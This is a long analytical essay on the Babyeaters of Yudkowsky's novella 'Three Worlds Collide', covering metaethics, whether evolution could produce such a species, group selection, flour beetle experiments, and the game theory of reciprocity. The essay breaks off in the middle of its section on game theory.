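# The Babyeaters of "Three Worlds Collide" and the Argument Against Moral Convergence

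## The story and the argument drawn from it

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) is a science-fiction novella in eight parts by an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence. It began to appear on the blog Overcoming Bias on 30 January 2009. In the novella, a human starship meets an intelligent alien species whose adults eat nearly all of their own children and regard this as the model of a good act. The crew calls the aliens Babyeaters. People who argue about ethics or artificial intelligence use the name as shorthand for a species that is clever, cooperative and scientifically advanced, but whose values neither evolution nor hard thinking would bring into line with human ones. Essays on AI risk were still linking to the opening chapter, Yudkowsky's *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)* (2009), fifteen years after he posted it.

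Yudkowsky's stated aim was "to illustrate some points on naturalistic metaethics and diverse other issues of rational conduct". Ordinary ethics is the study of which acts are right, while metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean, whether any of them are true, and what would make them true. A naturalist tries to answer the metaethical questions using only the world that science describes, including brains, their histories and what people come to want, without appealing to God or to moral facts outside that world. Readers were asking Yudkowsky at the time what sort of values aliens might have, and the novella was partly a reply. "Illustrate" is probably the right word for what it does. A story can make a philosophical claim vivid to someone who had trouble imagining it, but it is harder to say whether a story can also give that person a reason to believe the claim.

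### First contact

The story is set in a far future where artificial intelligence never worked, so humans still make the decisions. A research ship travels through a wormhole to a star that has just gone nova and finds an alien ship observing the same explosion. The aliens send petabytes of data, apparently a sizable part of their equivalent of the internet, followed by a short message. The humans have an old program that matches an alien body of writing against a human one, and it translates the message with a reported confidence of 70 per cent. Two of the four lines read "You have not kicked us" and "Therefore you eat babies", and the crew laughs.

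After a day with the archive, nobody is laughing. Recording after recording shows tall, crystalline, insect-like aliens bounding over sharp rocks after tiny fleeing figures, seizing them with pincers and putting them in their mouths. "Babies" is a mistranslation, and the narrator remarks that "preteens" would have been more accurate. The aliens' brains are small and dense, so a child has a full-sized brain while its body is still tiny, and it can talk. The children protest as the adults eat them, using the flickering internal lights that serve the species as speech.

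A Babyeater parent may spawn a hundred children, of whom one survives. The aliens call this the winnowing, and their texts describe it as a holy sacrifice that spares the tribe a later famine. The ship's Xenopsychologist traces it to ancestral tribes that punished any parent who went easy on its own young. Famine is no longer a threat, and the Babyeaters could have used their technology to modify themselves so that each parent had only one child. They chose not to, because they saw the winnowing as the central truth of life.

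The philosophical argument depends mostly on that refusal. Without it, the Babyeaters would be doing something dreadful only because the alternative was worse, and the humane response would be to send food and contraceptives. Some readers of *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)* took them that way. One compared the winnowing to human beings killing each other over scarce resources, which he thought was essentially the same when viewed from enough distance. Another replied that a spacefaring species could feed its young, re-engineer its own fertility, or use contraception. The Babyeaters could do any of these things, but they don't want to.

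The Babyeaters' language is consistent with their refusal. Their word for "good" literally means "to eat children", and their symbol for "wrong" is also their symbol for "mercy". The meaning of "good" explains the greeting: the humans held their fire, so they are good, so they eat babies. The Xenopsychologist suspects the aliens may have believed the last step literally.

Lady Sensory, the ship's sensor officer, then asks whether the crew could convince the aliens that they are wrong. "I don't believe that's how it works," says the Ship's Confessor, whose job is to guard the crew's sanity. He does not explain why, and nobody asks him to. Much of the later argument about the Babyeaters is about whether he is right.

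The rest of the plot matters less to that argument. The Babyeaters send a written appeal urging humans to eat their own children. A third species then arrives, the Superhappies, who have abolished their own pain and propose that all three peoples blend their values. In one of Yudkowsky's two endings humanity submits, and in the other the crew blows up a star to prevent that. His future humans also have customs that would appal most people today.

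### A species without villains

Yudkowsky took care not to make the aliens monsters. "If the Babyeaters were orcs the story would be simple," he told a reader, because the humans could just wipe them out. He wanted a conflict between good and good, in which the audience has to work out which side to take.

The Babyeaters love their children, and the winnowing depends on that love. They honour parents for overcoming it, and a species indifferent to its young would be giving nothing up. They also have literature, and a theory that every story is fundamentally about personal sacrifice and loss.

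The Babyeaters also act in good faith toward strangers. The crew thinks of the encounter as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a puzzle from game theory in which two parties each choose whether to cooperate or betray without knowing the other's choice. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The alien ship has its defences down, and Akon, the human commander, takes this as a gesture of goodwill. His pilot is unimpressed, with some reason. The human ship is so much stronger that alien shields would not have held, so the aliens lose nothing by leaving them down. One reader objected that the situation is not a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a crew can also raise its shields, which protects it without harming the other side.

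The Babyeaters give better evidence of their good faith a little later. By then they have received enough human writing and pictures to infer that humans do not eat their young, and they can guess how humans will feel about those who do. Their own science fiction includes a few stories in which heroes must exterminate monsters who spare their children. The survival of their species may be at stake, and they could fire on the one human ship and run. They hold their fire, and Akon refuses to shoot first for that reason.

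All the Babyeaters' wars were wars of extermination until they adopted the scientific method. The method brought the notion of a reasonable mistake, an error that someone makes by reasoning properly from too little data and does not need to be killed for. The Babyeaters decided that a large group that goes wrong together has probably made this kind of mistake, and wars between tribes stopped. Humans would still find fault with this history, because in the last of the wars the users of science killed everyone who rejected it, and the united society still executes individual heretics whose deviance it attributes to an inherent flaw.

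This easily overlooked episode can be used to argue both for and against the view that the Babyeaters would keep their central value forever. They changed their conduct on a moral question, whom one may kill, because they came to understand something about evidence, so reason can influence their morals. But the same revolution in thought left the winnowing unchanged.

The novelist Peter Watts was among the first outsiders to comment. In his blog post *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, written while new instalments were still coming out daily, he compared the story to what Jonathan Swift might have written with a background in game theory. He read the opening instalment as presenting a "peaceful, scientific, and undeniably moral civilization" based on eating babies, and a crew that finds it surprisingly hard to say why baby-eating is wrong.

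Both remarks are good, but they need some qualification. A people can be called moral because it has a demanding code and lives by it, often at great sacrifice, or because what it does is right. The Babyeaters are undeniably moral in the first sense, and they are disturbing because they fit it so well. In the second sense, Watts's "undeniably" would be startling. The crew members never really doubt that eating the children is wrong, and they throw up, weep and threaten mutiny over it. But they can't express that conviction in a way that would mean anything to a Babyeater. The story is mostly about this difficulty, which is different from being unable to justify a conviction to oneself.

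### Terminal values, realism and relativism

A terminal value is something that a person or a species values for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Most people value money as a means, but they usually value being free of pain for its own sake. Valuing something this way doesn't require wanting it without limit, since someone can love music for its own sake and still want silence most of the day.

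In the comments on *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, readers disagreed about what the Babyeaters value. One complained that the aliens were not strange enough, because their main value seemed to be the individual's sacrifice for the group, which is familiar to humans. Another replied that this confuses the cause of a value with its content. The Babyeaters came to think eating their young was good because it once helped the tribe, but that benefit plays no part in their moral reasoning. They think eating babies is good in itself. Similarly, humans like sweet things because calories were scarce for our ancestors, but people don't order dessert to avoid starvation.

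One way to tell a terminal value from a means is to remove the benefit and see whether the practice stops. In the story the benefit disappears and the Babyeaters carry on, which favours the reply, as does the literal meaning of their word for "good". I would not call the matter closed, because the complaint deserves more credit than it got. The aliens' own texts describe the winnowing as a great and noble sacrifice, and someone who valued sacrifice above everything would also refuse to eliminate the greatest occasion for it. If sacrifice is what the Babyeaters ultimately value, then they share a value with humans and differ over its proper form, and another form of sacrifice might conceivably replace the winnowing. The argument about moral convergence depends on the stronger reading, that they value eating the children for its own sake.

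Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what any person or species values. A realist can hold that it is wrong for a Babyeater to eat a talking, pleading child even if no Babyeater will ever recognize this. Moral relativism is the view that the truth of a moral claim depends on the standards of some person, culture or species. For a relativist, eating the child is right by Babyeater standards and wrong by human ones, and no further fact settles which standards are correct.

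The Master of Fandom, the crew's expert on fiction, raises a relativist objection. He gets as far as "You can't impose human standards on" before Lady Sensory slaps him. He then suggests that the children may want their parents to eat them, but the Xenopsychologist tells him that they don't, and that they run away. This makes it difficult to judge the Babyeaters by their own species' standards, because those standards belong to the one in a hundred who survived. A reader of *In Praise of Baby-Eating* argued that the other ninety-nine also have a perspective, and that it counts for at least as much.

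The same reader favoured ideal observer theory, which holds that the right verdict is roughly the one a fully informed and unbiased observer would reach. He thought the Babyeaters "simply wrong", since their evolution had left them unable to look at their own practice objectively, and he conceded that humans might be in the same condition without knowing it. Another participant answered that words like "mild" and "extreme" suffering depend on what the sufferer is used to, and that groups who take their own baseline for a universal standard have a bad record. The story cannot settle the dispute, because a realist and a relativist can accept all its events and still disagree about whether there is a moral truth that the Babyeaters fail to see.

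The Babyeaters do challenge a reassuring belief that often accompanies moral realism. People who liken moral truth to mathematical truth tend to expect any sufficiently able species to discover it, just as it would discover the prime numbers. The Babyeaters have probability theory and starships. If they could have these and still not see that the winnowing is wrong, a realist who makes the comparison has to explain why moral truth is so much harder to find, or give up the comparison.

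### Two kinds of convergence

Moral convergence can mean two things. Evolutionary convergence is the claim that intelligent species that evolved separately tend to arrive at similar moral norms. The usual argument for it is that any species capable of building a civilisation must first have learned to cooperate, and that cooperation requires much the same norms everywhere. Reflective convergence is the claim that minds with different starting values would come to agree if they knew more and reasoned better. A person can hold either view without the other, because evolution might produce species with very different norms that would agree after reflection, or species with similar norms that they would reject after reflection.

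Yudkowsky makes fun of the belief in evolutionary convergence by giving it to the aliens. In most Babyeater science fiction, the aliens whom the explorers meet also eat their children. In some of it, wise elder aliens explain that no species could evolve both sentience and cooperation without eating its children, and that any species that did would destroy itself in war. Humans make the same argument with their own norms in place of baby-eating, and a reader who finds the alien version parochial has at least some reason to re-examine the human one.

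Akon may make the opposite error. Halfway through the novella, he complains to the Confessor that each of the species at the nova has empathy and a sense of fairness, and asks, "Wasn't that supposed to be enough?" He thinks these traits have only given the species enough in common to be horrible by one another's standards, and he concludes that nearly every other species humanity meets will be horrible too. He admits that his sample is tiny, and it is also one that Yudkowsky made up.

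One coherent example is enough to show that divergence is possible, but not that it is common. Showing that it is common would require knowing how evolution usually goes on other worlds, and a novelist's choice of aliens is no evidence about that. In the comments on *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a reader whom the others address as Carl estimated that a large share of evolved civilisations, perhaps the great majority, probably have values at least as abhorrent as the Babyeaters', though he added that it is very hard to be confident. He was also one of the sharpest critics of the Babyeaters' biology, and thought they were a poor example to use in support of the claim.

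### The argument in premises

Yudkowsky told his readers that he believed the point he made with the Babyeaters, but he never set it out as a formal argument. The reconstruction below draws on the refusal, the aliens' scientific competence and the Confessor's reply to Lady Sensory.

1. Evolution can produce an intelligent, social species with a terminal value that humans find abhorrent, such as eating its own sentient young.
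2. Such a value can survive knowledge and reflection. Its holders can understand the world, know where the value came from, reason carefully, and keep it.
3. No argument must move every mind that understands it.

Therefore, neither evolution nor intelligence guarantees a shared morality.

The conclusion denies only that moral convergence is guaranteed, so most species in the galaxy could still agree about most things. Moral realism could also be true, because there could be moral truths that some minds never reach.

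Premise 1 alone rules out any guarantee of moral convergence from evolution. Premises 2 and 3 address the guarantee from intelligence. Premise 3 concerns all possible minds, including those no natural process would ever build, while premise 2 concerns minds that evolution might really produce, after they have done their best thinking. Someone could grant that a mind immune to every moral argument is possible in principle and still expect any creature with a history like the Babyeaters', with its love for its young and its respect for evidence, to be persuaded eventually. Premise 3 therefore gives premise 2 some support without establishing it, and premise 2 is the part of the argument most open to challenge.

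Some objections challenge premise 1 by questioning the Babyeaters' biology. Within days of publication, Carl and others asked why selection would favour a tribe that spends so much on children it is about to eat, when a tribe that bred less and fed its young better should outcompete it. Another objection is that cooperation pushes all social species towards similar norms. If this is only a tendency, it doesn't refute premise 1, but it does affect how common Babyeaters would be.

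One objection to Premise 2 is that the Babyeaters' values already conflict. They love the children they eat, and if they thought about that love for long enough, they might stop treating it as an obstacle to overcome. The ideal observer theorist on Watts's blog suggested a drastic version of the experiment, in which technology would force the adults to feel what the children feel, but wondered whether even that would be enough.

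Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant reject premise 3 because they hold that some moral requirements follow from being a rational agent. On their view, a mind that understood the argument but was unmoved by it would be making a mistake in reasoning, like someone who accepts the premises of a proof and rejects the theorem. Much depends on what "move" means here. An argument might persuade a Babyeater that the winnowing is wrong in the human sense of "wrong" without changing its behaviour, because being wrong in that sense has no bearing on what it wants. A Kantian has to show that reason can change what the Babyeater does as well as what it says.

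The phrase "a shared morality" in the conclusion raises a different worry. If the alien word that the program translates as "good" does not mean good, the two species may not be disagreeing about morality. They may be talking about different things while fighting over what to do. The conclusion would then need to be reworded as a claim about motives and goals, which might weaken it very little.

The stipulation charge, that the story writes its conclusion into its premises, applies to premises 1 and 2 together. The Babyeaters decline to change themselves because Yudkowsky wrote them that way, and more scenes of them declining would not add evidence that real creatures would do the same. The charge applies less to premise 3, which is a general claim about arguments and minds that a philosopher could defend or attack without referring to the story.

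## Could evolution produce a species that values eating its young?

Premise 1 requires that evolution could produce an intelligent species that regularly eats its own children and values the practice for its own sake. Yudkowsky's first readers argued almost entirely about the eating, because several doubted that natural selection would allow it. Whether the species would value the practice matters at least as much to the argument, and Charles Darwin discussed a similar possibility in 1871.

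### The history the story gives

In *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the ship's Xenopsychologist works out the aliens' past from their archive. Their ancestors produced hundreds of offspring in a spawning season, as many fish do. They began farming crystal when they were only about as clever as chimpanzees. The adults formed tribes to guard their farmland and penned their young in herds to feed them, but they could not grow enough crystal for all the young.

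Each parent still had a reason to put as many children as possible into the tribal pen, since the more it put in, the more of its own would survive. When every parent did this, the food ran short. The tribe as a whole raised more young if fewer children shared the food and attention, so the adults ate the surplus. A parent who hid a child, or merely went easy on its own offspring, gained at the expense of everyone else's, and the tribe treated it as human tribes treat traitors.

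Finally, the Xenopsychologist explains how the habit became a morality. The Babyeaters evolved emotions for enforcing the winnowing, and evolution put the same emotions to other uses as their societies grew more complex. They acquired honour, friendship and concern for the tribe, much as humans did, but theirs grew out of feelings about killing children, which is how their word for "good" got its literal meaning.

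One reader wondered why the babies don't eat each other. If only one child in a hundred survives, a child that kills its rivals or quickly outgrows them has an enormous advantage, and the reader expected this to favour large, fast-growing children with small brains. The story doesn't explain why this doesn't happen, though close supervision of the pen might prevent it.

### Why animals rarely hold back for the group

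The winnowing harms the parent and benefits the tribe, so the story depends on group selection, in which natural selection acts through the differing success of whole groups. Scientific American's *What's Good for the Group* recounts that Darwin thought moral men might do no better than immoral men, but that tribes of moral men would do better than other tribes. In the twentieth century, the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals commonly limit their own breeding so that the local group does not outgrow its food supply. Most biologists came to reject this. In *On The False Allure of Group Selection*, the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby counts the rejection of such ideas as part of the most important advance in the subject since Darwin.

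Yudkowsky's *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007) explains the difficulty with foxes and rabbits. Suppose some foxes carry a gene that makes them have fewer cubs, so that the rabbits don't run out. The rabbits they spare do not go only to foxes with the same gene. Unrestrained foxes eat them too and raise more cubs on them, so the gene for restraint becomes rarer even while the foxes as a whole benefit from it. It can spread only if

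C / B < F

where C is the cost to the animal that holds back, B is the benefit to those who gain, and F (usually written F-ST) is the average relatedness between an animal and the neighbours who share the benefit. If a fox gives up one cub and its neighbours raise four more as a result, F has to be greater than a quarter. Full siblings have a relatedness of about a half, so restraint could spread among them. Among strangers F is close to zero, and almost no benefit is large enough.

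In a simulation that Yudkowsky cites, altruism reduces an individual's fitness by 3 per cent, and a group of only altruists is twice as fit as a group of only selfish animals. Altruists and selfish animals coexist when each group has 25 members and newcomers from other groups replace a fifth of those that die. Doubling either the group size or the fitness loss eliminates the altruists. Once the loss exceeds 10 per cent, group selection works only in groups of about five. A Babyeater who secretly saved a second child would have twice as many surviving children, so obedience reduces its fitness by far more than 10 per cent.

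Punishment can remove the advantage of cheating. Suppose that a parent gains g surviving offspring by cheating, that the tribe catches cheats with probability p, and that a caught cheat loses L offspring. Cheating is advantageous only if g is greater than p × L. If the tribe notices most cheats and kills them or their young, a parent does better by obeying, even if it is unrelated to anyone who benefits. Yudkowsky had allowed for this in 2007, when he wrote that evolved enforcement mechanisms "change the game entirely".

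Evolution must also favour punishing cheats, which takes effort and may be dangerous. A parent who obeys the rule but leaves the punishing to others gets the benefit without the effort or risk. Selection would favour such freeloaders until too few enforcers remained. The Babyeaters solve this by also punishing those who fail to punish. Once most of the tribe does this, failing to punish harms a parent's prospects as much as cheating does. Enforcement also takes little effort, because where nearly everyone obeys there is seldom anyone to punish.

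But punishment could sustain almost any rule, whether it required a tribe's members to eat children, save them, or hop on one leg at noon. It explains how the winnowing might last once it was universal, but gives no reason to expect that rule rather than another. The story relies on competition between tribes for that. Yudkowsky said the essential premise was a chimp-level species, already good at tracking reputations, in which tribes punish non-punishers and exterminate one another. He added that the Babyeaters do not have two sexes, so a victorious tribe kills everyone on the losing side, whereas human victors might kill only the men. Extermination on that scale makes selection between tribes much stronger. Carl, the most persistent critic in the comments, thought it would also eliminate the Babyeaters.

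### Carl's objection and Yudkowsky's replies

Carl began by asking why the Babyeaters did not keep a separate pen for each family. The tribe could divide the food among parents, and each parent could produce only as many young as it could feed from its share. If parents had trouble recognizing their own offspring, they could mark them with a scent. Producing vast numbers of children with full-sized brains only to destroy them seemed to him a huge waste of energy.

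Yudkowsky answered that evolution fails to do many things that seem like good ideas, and that Babyeater brains are naturally small and need few resources. Carl replied that separate pens were the simpler development. In the story, some parents tried to hide their own children, so they could evidently recognize them. Feeding one's own young in preference to others is also extremely common among animals, unlike an elaborate set of instincts for policing a communal cull. The Xenopsychologist doesn't mention that a common pen should lead adults to neglect farming as well as overbreed, since a parent gains no special advantage from growing more food if all the children share it equally.

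Yudkowsky said it would be cheating to describe something that evolution could not produce. But he had needed baby-eating aliens for his story, he admitted, "so I wrote the bottom line first," and he worked out the explanation afterward. He was willing to defend the biology up to a point, beyond which the real reason for any feature of the aliens was that he had wanted aliens who ate babies. He recommended the MST3K Mantra, advice from the television comedy *Mystery Science Theater 3000* to remember that it's just a show and relax.

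In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Yudkowsky had accused the group selectionists of writing the bottom line first. They began with a picture of nature that they found beautiful and then looked for reasons why nature would match it. The admission affects what the story can count as evidence for, but it does not make the biology wrong. The same essay points out that even an answer from a disreputable source deserves a neutral check, and Carl later gave the biology one.

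Yudkowsky also appealed to ants, whose workers help raise their sisters and stop one another from breeding although they are not genetically identical. The reply was that an ant worker is more closely related to her sisters than she would be to her own offspring, so her interests largely match the colony's. Unrelated Babyeaters have no such common interest. Yudkowsky pointed out that some ant workers do cheat and that others police them. He thought it was not crazy to suppose that, if imperfect relatedness can support policing, punishment of non-punishers could support it among clever animals. He claimed only that he should be able to get away with this in fiction, and said he would have to rethink it from scratch in real life.

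To put numbers on his objection, Carl then imagined a tribe that spends 90 per cent of its effort on reproduction and 10 per cent on food for the pen. It produces 5,000 offspring but only enough food for 30, so the adults eat the other 4,970. A new allele, or gene variant, which Carl called X, then appears in the tribe. Its carriers punish anyone who does not put most of their effort into food, and anyone who does not join in the punishing. The tribe shifts effort from producing children it would soon eat to feeding children who will grow up. Each adult tends to have more surviving offspring, the tribe wins more of its wars, and X spreads. The more closely X matches births to food, the better the tribe does and the fewer children it eats.

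By these figures, the winnowing tribe wastes most of its effort. If it has 100 units of effort, each birth takes 90/5,000, or 0.018 units, and feeding each survivor takes 10/30, or about 0.33 units. A tribe that produced only the children it could feed would use about 0.35 units on each, and could raise roughly 285 instead of 30. The winnowing tribe would not last long against a rival that raised nine times as many young.

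Yudkowsky replied that producing an infant takes far fewer resources than feeding an older child. The adults eat the children just before the children begin to grow quickly, when most of the resources needed to raise them have not yet been used. Let b be the resources needed to produce a child and keep it until the winnowing, and let f be the further resources needed to raise it to adulthood. The strength of the reply depends on the ratio of f to b. In the story, a hundred children are born for each survivor, so the winnowing tribe uses 100b + f for every adult it raises, while a tribe with no surplus births uses b + f. If f is a thousand times b, the winnowing tribe uses only about 10 per cent more, and some side benefit might make up the difference. Yudkowsky suggested, for example, that a severe cull weeds out children with weak immune systems or poor intelligence. But if f is only a hundred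 times b, the winnowing tribe uses nearly twice as much for each adult.

Carl pointed to the story's pictures, in which the children are big enough to see beside the adults, so the difference in size cannot be absurdly large. The children can also talk, so they have presumably been eating for as long as it takes to learn a language, which raises b and weakens Yudkowsky's reply.

Yudkowsky also answered that evolution often misses improvements. A biologist can often say "It just didn't" when asked why evolution did not make some useful change. X requires more than one genetic change, and a lone carrier who suddenly judged the rest of the tribe to be evil would be cast out. But Carl thought that one or two determined punishers could make a whole group comply, since others would join them if their threat was credible. Demanding more farming doesn't require anyone to spare a child, so it need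 not conflict with the winnowing. The baby-eating norm must also have been rare once, and whatever allowed a few winnowers to impose it on a tribe that lacked it should also allow a few carriers of X to impose their own norm.

That last reply is hard to answer. Yudkowsky admitted he was assuming that a complicated adaptation evolved and a simpler one did not follow it. He said that this does happen in real biology and that he was "not yet ashamed" of using it as a premise for fiction. Carl withdrew an earlier claim that there would be no baby-eating at all. He thought some might remain because enforcement is never perfect, but he did not expect tribes to go on producing many times more children than they kept. He found "a probabilistic surprise" in the story rather than a contradiction.

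Carl and Yudkowsky agreed that Babyeaters are possible, and Carl has the stronger argument about whether they are likely. Premise 1 requires only that they be possible. Carl did not reject the premise anyway, since he expected abhorrent evolved moralities to be common. He said he was irritated to see a dubious example when Yudkowsky could have chosen one "both more probable AND more abhorrent". Yudkowsky asked him twice to name one.

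Carl's complaint was partly practical. Readers who already accept that an alien morality might be horrible need only a symbol for it, so the details of how the aliens evolved don't matter. But optimistic science-fiction fans, who expect advanced aliens to be nice, need an example that could plausibly happen. He advised starting from something common among species on Earth and extrapolating from there.

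### Wade's flour beetles

Yudkowsky's one piece of laboratory evidence was an experiment he describes in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, in which the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected insect populations for low numbers of adults. According to Yudkowsky, the adults adapted to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae", rather than to restrain their breeding as an old-school group selectionist might have expected. He thought this obvious in retrospect, since eating other individuals' children keeps numbers down without any sacrifice by the eater. This passage probably inspired the Babyeaters. Carl thought so, and Yudkowsky cited the experiment when he defended their biology.

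Wade's landmark experiment (1976), described in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, used the red flour beetle, *Tribolium castaneum*. Every 37 days he selected among whole populations, favouring those with many adults in one treatment and those with few in another. He also examined how population size changed when selection acted only on individuals within each population. Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) report in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* that after nine rounds, the populations selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20. According to University of Utah lecture slides, which mostly support scepticism about group selection in nature, group selection has proved more powerful in flour beetles than the models predict.

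The claim about cannibalism is less secure. Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Deep Atheism and AI Risk*, an essay on the distrust of nature that runs through Yudkowsky's work, checked Wade's paper and did not find the result there. A table on the paper's last page shows that beetles from the populations selected for small size ate eggs and larvae at lower rates than the control beetles did, and at about the same rates as beetles from those selected for large size. Carlsmith also found nothing specifically about female larvae, and wondered whether Yudkowsky had cited the wrong paper.

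The table gives only an average for each treatment, so cannibalism could have risen in some populations. Goldsby and colleagues do report a pattern that would support Yudkowsky's claim, writing that beetles ate one another less when the experiment favoured large groups and more when it favoured small ones. But this is a brief summary in the introduction to a study of digital organisms. It gives no rates, does not mention female larvae, and is hard to reconcile with the averages in Wade's table. Yudkowsky's general claim may still be right, but neither account supports his detail about the female larvae.

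"Adapted to cannibalize" is also misleading if it suggests a new behaviour, because adult flour beetles ordinarily eat eggs. *Priority determines Tribolium competitive outcome in a food-limited environment* suggests that this may have delayed the growth of its laboratory populations. Selection could change how often the beetles eat eggs, because the tendency is heritable. In *Physiological Bases of Genetic Differences in Cannibalism Behavior*, Giray, Luyten and colleagues (2001) studied strains of a related species, the confused flour beetle, that had kept distinct high and low rates of cannibalism for more than twenty years without selection to maintain the difference.

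Even if Yudkowsky is right about the beetles, they are an awkward precedent for the Babyeaters. Wade chose the populations with the fewest adults, which favours cannibal groups because they destroy their own future members. Babyeater tribes, by contrast, succeed by having more adults than their enemies. The matching treatment is the one that favoured large populations, in which cannibalism went down, according to Goldsby and colleagues.

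An experiment with hens supports the same conclusion. The biologist David Sloan Wilson, a leading defender of group selection, describes it in ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*. William Muir, an animal breeder, tried to increase egg production in caged hens. When he bred from the best layer in each cage, production fell, because the best layers were often bullies that prospered by suppressing their cage-mates. After six generations the hens were plucking and killing one another. When he instead bred from all the hens in the most productive cages, the birds became peaceful and production rose by 160 per cent in six generations.

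Wilson tells the story to show that group selection is stronger than its critics think, and to that extent it makes the Babyeaters more plausible. But in Muir's cages, selection for productive groups reduced the killing. The Babyeaters need conditions in which killing the young makes a group more productive, as it might when food is so short that everyone in an overcrowded pen would starve. Neither experiment tested those conditions. And as Carl argued, a tribe facing them would do even better by having fewer children.

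### Eating the young in nature, and Darwin's bees

Carl advised starting from something common on Earth, and many animals eat their young. Carlsmith mentions a mother crab standing in a writhing pile of her own offspring and eating them. In many fish species, a male that guards eggs will eat some of his own clutch. Burying beetles may come closest to the winnowing. They raise their larvae on a small animal's carcass, often lay more eggs than the carcass can support, and eat some of the young larvae, which leaves more food for the rest.

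None of this requires group selection. A burying beetle that thins its own brood may leave more surviving offspring than one that lets the whole brood go hungry, so the beetle that does the eating benefits. Laying too many eggs can also make sense for a parent that cannot predict how many will hatch, provided that eggs take little energy to produce. It is therefore fairly easy to imagine an intelligent species whose ancestors lived like this, with each family culling its own young rather than putting them in a common pen. A hundred births for every survivor would be excessive, but perhaps such parents would routinely kill two children out of five.

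This species would answer most of Carl's objections, but unlike the Babyeaters, it would be under no pressure to evolve public feelings of honour and disgrace about culling. A parent who culls its own brood for its own advantage needs no encouragement from the neighbours, so nobody has to detect cheats or punish the merciful. The descendants might regard culling as we regard weaning, as an ordinary and sometimes sad part of raising children. The Babyeaters treat it as the model of a good act because their ancestors had to force it on one another. The common pen, though the least plausible part of their history, explains why they moralize about eating children.

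Social insects suggest one way such a species could evolve. Honeybee workers can lay eggs, and other workers usually eat them, so bees already enforce a rule about reproduction by eating the young, though they lack minds that could have opinions about it. Because the members of a colony are close relatives, selection can favour this policing without reputations or extermination warfare.

In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin wrote that he believed any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a moral sense if its intellect became nearly as developed as ours, but he did not think it would be exactly our moral sense. He gave the extreme example of people raised under precisely the same conditions as hive bees. Unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty" to kill their brothers, as worker bees do, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.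 He thought such a creature would still have a conscience, or some feeling of right and wrong.

Darwin expected this because of his theory of how conscience arises. A social animal sometimes follows a brief, strong impulse at the expense of a steadier social instinct. Once the impulse fades, the social instinct remains, and an animal with a good memory will look back on what it did and feel dissatisfied. Darwin thought conscience begins with this dissatisfaction. In humans the steady instinct is usually sympathy for companions, so a person who has harmed them feels remorse. In Darwin's bee it would be the instinct to protect the hive, so she would feel remorse for having let a brother live.

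The winnowing has the same structure, with love for one's own child as the impulse that passes and loyalty to the tribe as the instinct that stays. Darwin's example has a firmer basis in biology, because real bees already do the killing and he had to invent only the intelligence. But the killing and the intelligence may not go together. No insect society has come close to human intelligence, and the close kinship and fixed roles that hold a hive together may remove much of the need for it. Apes and humans deal with rivals and allies whose interests differ from their own, and many biologists think this helped make them clever. A species under those pressures would have reasons to bargain and keep track of favours, whatever it did with its young, which might push it towards norms that humans would recognize.

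## Do separately evolved intelligent species tend toward shared norms?

Someone who believes in evolutionary convergence can accept that Babyeaters are biologically possible and still expect such species to be rare. If there are only a few good ways to live in large groups, honesty, loyalty and fair dealing should appear on other worlds for much the same reason wings would.

### Eyes, wings and colonies

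Convergent evolution is the independent appearance of similar traits in separate lineages that faced similar problems. Birds, bats and insects each evolved wings. Humans and octopuses both have eyes with a lens that focuses an image on a retina, although their last common ancestor had no such eye. The eyes are similar because there are few ways to form a sharp image, but some of their differences come from their separate evolutionary histories. In human eyes, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap, which creates a blind spot. In octopus eyes, the fibres run behind those cells, so there is no blind spot.

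The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that if the history of life started again, small accidents would lead to very different animals and probably to nothing like us. In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), the philosopher Russell Powell asks which cases of convergence count against Gould. Many are weak evidence against him because the lineages reused developmental machinery they had both inherited. Even the eyes of humans and octopuses develop with the help of related genes. Powell thinks minds are a better case than bodies, since complex brains evolved separately in vertebrates, arthropods, and octopuses and their relatives, but human-like intelligence, with language and accumulated learning, has appeared only once.

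The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum is more confident about behaviour. In *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2020), he argues that natural selection works wherever there is life, so biologists can infer something about how aliens behave without knowing what they are made of. He expects social aliens to help relatives and return favours, as animals on Earth do. Vampire bats, for example, starve within a few days if they don't feed. A bat that has fed well will regurgitate blood for a hungry roost-mate, and does so more readily for one that has fed it before.

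But animal societies have converged on more than one design. Naked mole-rats are mammals, yet a colony has one breeding queen and many workers that never breed, much like ants or termites. If an intelligent species evolved from such a society, its conscience might be closer to that of Darwin's imaginary bees than to ours.

### When it pays to return a favour

Game theory provides the strongest support for the convergence argument, because its results depend on payoffs and would be the same on any planet. Suppose two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 5 and the victim gets 0. Betrayal therefore earns more points in any single encounter.

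Now suppose that after each encounter there is a probability w that the same two meet again. A reciprocator cooperates the first time and afterwards copies whatever its partner did last. Two reciprocators cooperate throughout, and each can expect

3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 / (1 − w)

A player who always betrays a reciprocator gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round. A subtler cheater alternates between betraying and cooperating, and gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. The table shows each player's expected payoff against a reciprocator.

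| Chance of meeting again (w) | Reciprocates | Always betrays | Alternates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 6 | 6 | 6.7 |
| 2/3 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 9/10 | 30 | 14 | 26.3 |

With these payoffs, reciprocity is stable when w is at least two-thirds, which means an average of at least three encounters. In general, w must be at least as large as both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S), where T is the payoff for betraying a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual betrayal and S for being the victim. The political scientist Robert Axelrod showed that when neither of these two cheats does better than a reciprocator, no other strategy does.

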